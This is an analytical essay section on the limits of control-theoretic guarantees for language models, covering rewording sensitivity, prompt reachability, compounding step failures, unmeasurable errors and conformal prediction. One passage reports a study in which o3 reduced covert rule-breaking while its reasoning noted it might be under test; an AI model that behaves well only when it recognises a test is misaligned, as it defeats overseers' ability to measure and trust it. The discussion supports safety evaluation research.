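The 23% figure somewhat overstates how often models switch between right and wrong, because declining to answer counts as a third grade. On one factual test, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. It answered 9.1% of questions correctly in their original wording and 6.8% by majority across wordings, so at most 15.9% of questions can have switched to or from correct. The remaining mismatches must be switches between answering wrongly and declining. Some paraphrases were also faulty (human annotators judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent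 to the original), but a stricter check led to the same conclusions.

The newest models in that study, from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families, are well behind the current frontier. More recent evidence is mixed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that interpret pathology images. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but did not measurably change accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports signs that the wording of answer choices still affects scores in open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

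In contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 paraphrased prompts that asked whether to attend first to a living being or an object. It found no statistically reliable shift in the overall rate of one choice, though individual answers could still have changed. The paper doesn't extend this result to arbitrary rewording.

### Correcting the average shift

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) looked for an efficient way to reduce such sensitivity. They studied formatting changes, typos, markup and invisible characters, rather than paraphrases. They found that these changes both scatter a model's output scores around their original values and shift their average. The shift acts like a constant disturbance.

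Let C be the largest average shift in a score, c the largest change to any of the n input numbers, and γ the score's Lipschitz constant. For a collection of m inputs, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − φ, the score moves by no more than

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

They conclude that a small γ can't make a model robust if C is large, but this doesn't follow with ordinary Euclidean length. No such input change is longer than c√n, so neither the score nor its average can move by more than γc√n. C therefore has to shrink along with γ. The limit γc√n is also always lower than the second term of the formula. But the practical case for removing the shift doesn't depend on this argument, because known Lipschitz bounds for language models can be as useless as the 10²⁶⁴ found for one transformer.

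Zhou and colleagues remove the shift by fitting a linear function that predicts it from the model's internal features, then subtracting the prediction from the scores. Fitting the function requires pairs of clean and altered prompts, but not the correct answers. The table shows average results for classification tasks. A prompt counts as certified if the method guarantees a correct answer for at least 90% of random changes of the same kind.

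| Model | Change | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts | Certified before | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | formatting | 26% | 20% | −5% | 8% | 17% |
| Olmo-3-7B | formatting | 17% | 68% | −4% | 9% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-8B | formatting | 18% | 93% | −3% | 9% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | typos and characters | 21% | 66% | −16% | 21% | 30% |
| Olmo-3-7B | typos and characters | 27% | 51% | −13% | 9% | 14% |
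| Qwen-3-8B | typos and characters | 3% | 55% | −1% | 32% | 64% |

The correction usually recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but it made the models worse on clean prompts, sometimes much worse. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model did well at first and then lost more than 1% of its accuracy, so these losses aren't typical of language models. The certificates are among the few for text changes in models of this size. They cover random changes of a known kind, and calculating them generally requires the correct answers.

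### What a prompt can reach

A deliberate choice of words can change the output much more than an accidental one. In control theory, the reachable set contains every output that some input can produce from a given starting state. A system is controllable if it can reach every desired output from every starting state.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied these definitions to prompts. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to put in front of each one. These prompts could make the true next token the model's most likely output at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely, this worked at least 85% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer could make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

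The models, such as Llama-7b, are now of historical interest, but the result illustrates a lasting problem for robust control. A natural way to define a small disturbance to a text is to limit the number of inserted tokens. If four tokens can reverse the order of the outputs, this limit does little to bound how far the output can move.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates reachable sets by sampling. It divides the outputs into N groups, such as ten ranges of a formality score. If a group has probability p, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one group with probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten groups and p = 0.05, this chance falls below 5% with 104 samples. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model, but it doesn't cover groups with probability below p.

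One experiment tested whether models could write stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the prompt gave the model its score and the target. Without examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models also overshot the target, even though the feedback showed the size of their error.

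A model that can reach a score may still miss it when asked for it. In a single turn without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

A finding that a model isn't controllable may reflect failure from a few unusual starting texts. To estimate which outputs are reachable from at least 90% of starting texts, Cheng and colleagues keep only the outputs that they can reach from every sampled text. This can exclude outputs that belong in the set, although they state that it can't. An output reachable from exactly 90% of starting texts has only about a 4% chance of being reachable from all 30 texts in a sample. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the guarantees don't transfer to a different distribution of prompts or a different way of scoring the output.

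### Layers, tokens and tool calls

A stability theorem describes how a state changes from one time step to the next. Pakniyat distinguishes three clocks in a language model that uses tools:

- Layers: a deterministic calculation with a fixed number of steps, such as 12 in GPT-2 small.
- Tokens: a random process that can continue for thousands of steps.
- Tool calls: events at irregular times. The model stops writing, a program or machine acts, and its result enters the text all at once.

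A proof for one kind of time step doesn't carry over to the others. For example, the two-token filter test tracked activations from layer to layer and didn't cover the choice of successive tokens.

A transformer's state grows with each token, whereas a pendulum always has two state variables. Pakniyat proves that the keys and values a transformer stores for earlier tokens form an exact state, because together with the next token they determine the probabilities for the token after it. Each token adds its own keys and values to this state. Bhargava and colleagues also note that either the user or the model writes the next token. In a physical loop, the controller and the plant act at the same time.

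One repair uses the model's limited context. If the program drops the oldest tokens once the context is full, the successive contexts form a Markov chain with finitely many states, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Pakniyat shows that a model that always picks the most likely token must therefore eventually enter a loop. But GPT-2 small has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible contexts, so the theorem gives no useful limit on when the loop begins.

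Because language models usually choose tokens at random, we need to measure the distance between probability distributions over texts instead of between individual texts. Suppose rewording a prompt shifts at most 1% of the probability from some next tokens to others, as long as both runs have produced the same text so far. We can then pair the random choices in the two runs so that their first 100 tokens match with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 1% bound no longer applies after the first difference. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but the output can still change abruptly, because a tiny shift in probability can reverse the choice between tokens at 50.1% and 49.9%.

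### A 1% chance of failure over 100 steps

Small risks add up over long tasks. If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of failure per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To complete 100 steps without a failure 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate of about 0.05% per step.

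Pakniyat proves a version that doesn't require independence. If each claim has a probability of at least α of being wrong when all earlier claims were right, the chance that M claims in a row are correct is at most (1 − α)ᴹ. This upper bound on reliability applies only to an unbroken series of correct claims, so a model that corrects a mistake can still finish with the right answer.

Feedback can reduce the risk of failure considerably. If a checker repairs 90% of failures before they cause harm, the effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the risk of at least one unrepaired failure over 100 steps falls from 63% to about 9.5%. This assumes the checker is equally good at every step. A checker that shares the model's blind spots will miss the same kind of mistake each time. Pakniyat leaves measuring α for real models and tasks to future work.

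### Disturbances nobody can list

Robust control assumes that the designer can bound the disturbances a system will face. An engineer can require a drone to withstand winds of up to 10 metres per second, for example, but there is no comparable number for an open-ended assistant. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness by the same kind of min-max problem as in robust training, where the maximum is over a set of changes to the data. Its examples include spelling mistakes, mixed languages, very long prompts, hostile instructions and unfamiliar subjects. Nobody can search this set completely, and some of the changes in it should alter the model's answer.

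Even a narrow set can be too large to check. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable forms, there are about 95 trillion versions. Randomised smoothing avoids checking them all by running the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the results. Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes several runs per prompt, and that the combined answer can't be expected to be good if the model does badly on altered prompts.

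Attackers make failures more likely because they choose a disturbance after studying the system. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, an ordinary user will rarely send one, but an attacker who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. A guided search may need far fewer attempts. In the BarrierSteer tests, optimised attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones.

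Designers can restore a limit on a language model's inputs and outputs by restricting its interface. If the model receives only five sensor readings and chooses among three recovery regions, they can state exactly which inputs and outputs are possible.

### Testing a system that can recognise tests

Engineers measure a system's behaviour in tests to decide whether it belongs to their uncertainty set. This process, called identification, assumes that the system behaves the same way after the test. A language model may break this assumption because, unlike a disk drive, it may be able to tell from the prompt that someone is testing it and behave differently.

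OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence of this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that recognising the tests caused part of the improvement.

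More tests of the same kind wouldn't remove this error. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in use, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails the tests it recognises. As the developer runs more tests, the measured failure rate approaches 0.5% rather than 5%.

Statistical limits on the failure rate are also weaker if the model can recognise tests. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in tests is below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of those tests, only 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, where the failure rate could be as high as 1%. Tests that replay real use are harder to recognise. Monitoring after release measures behaviour in use directly, but it finds a failure only after it has happened.

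Updates cause a simpler problem, because a certificate applies to particular weights and retraining the model creates a new plant that the certificate doesn't cover. Changing the model's instructions or tools can have the same effect. Operators can keep using a fixed version and repeat the tests before replacing it. To carry the old certificate over, they would have to bound how much the two versions' outputs differ for every permitted input, which again requires a meaningful distance between texts.

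### Errors that no instrument can measure

A temperature controller's error is the difference between the target temperature and the measured one. No instrument measures harm, honesty or helpfulness, so researchers train classifiers to estimate them. The guarantee then covers the classifier's score rather than the property itself, as in the barrier theorems. Cheng and colleagues also use a neural network to measure formality.

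Such a sensor can fail suddenly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that separated honest from dishonest responses with a score of at least 0.9997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On reworded versions of held-out questions, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all the models tested. Replacing a few words lowered the score about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the switch to held-out questions may have contributed as much as the rewording.

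Language models that judge other models' answers are sensitive to the instructions they are given. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts by features such as length, verb choice and the role assigned to the judge. None of these features explained agreement among the judges better than chance, so developers can't rely on simple rules about wording to choose a trustworthy judge.

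Feedback makes a sensor's mistakes matter more because it gives the system many chances to find one. Suppose the sensor is a classifier that misses 2% of harmful answers, and a program keeps generating answers until one passes. If every answer to a particular prompt is harmful and the misses are independent, the chance that one gets through within 50 attempts is about 64%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk. People can also label a random sample of the accepted answers to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier misses. The problem is smaller for requirements that ordinary software can check, such as a spending limit.

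### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a strict limit on errors with one that holds at a chosen rate. Suppose a language model has chosen target temperatures in 99 past cases, and an engineer knows how far each was from the best one. The engineer sorts these errors and uses the 90th smallest, 4 degrees, as the limit.

If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the error has at least a 90% chance of being 4 degrees or less. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model works.

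The result is close to the error bound that the stability template needs, but it has several gaps:

- Up to 10% of errors may exceed 4 degrees, and nothing limits their size.
- The 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of cases are emergencies, the limit could hold in 99% of ordinary cases and only 9% of emergencies.
- New users, an attacker or a model update can make future cases unlike the past ones. The controller can also do this itself, because acting on the model's answers changes which situations arise next.

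A separate 90% guarantee at each step of a long task gives almost no assurance about the whole run. The engineer can instead treat each complete run as one case and record its largest error. The guarantee then covers the whole run, but it requires more data. To get a finite error limit that holds in 99.9% of runs, the engineer needs at least 999 recorded runs with known correct answers.

### How control theorists reply

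Control theorists can answer that few systems meet these assumptions at first. Engineers restrict how people use a system, add protective equipment and redesign parts until the theorems apply. The same approach could work for language models.

Some questions become answerable when the set of possible outputs is narrowed. Cheng and colleagues suggest reducing it to two groups, safe and unsafe. By their formula, 368 samples are then enough to find, with 95% confidence, any group that occurs at least 1% of the time. But in the earlier example, a 1% risk per answer grew to 63% over 100 steps. The result also depends on which prompts are chosen and how outputs are judged safe.

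Redesigned architectures could restore a fixed state and known dynamics. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When control meets large language models* that state-space models let engineers analyse controllability and stability inside a language model and so ensure bounded, reliable outputs. The prescribed-gain models described earlier show that part of this is possible. However, bounded outputs are a weak requirement, because every language model's output probabilities lie between 0 and 1, even when its answers are wrong.

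The most successful state-space language models also give up some of the structure that makes the analysis easy. For a linear system with n states and fixed matrices A and B, engineers can test controllability by checking whether the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, explain that this test doesn't carry over directly to Mamba, because its matrices change with the input. They instead calculate how strongly each token in a given text can influence later states and outputs. This helps to explain how the model processes that text, but it isn't a guarantee for other texts.

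Outer safety layers are the strongest reply when a language model controls a machine. A filter like the one in the previous section checks the model's numerical targets and doesn't depend on how the model behaved in tests. For a chatbot, the output that matters is text, so unless ordinary software can check the requirement, the outer layer has to be another learned classifier, which brings back the problem of measuring harm.
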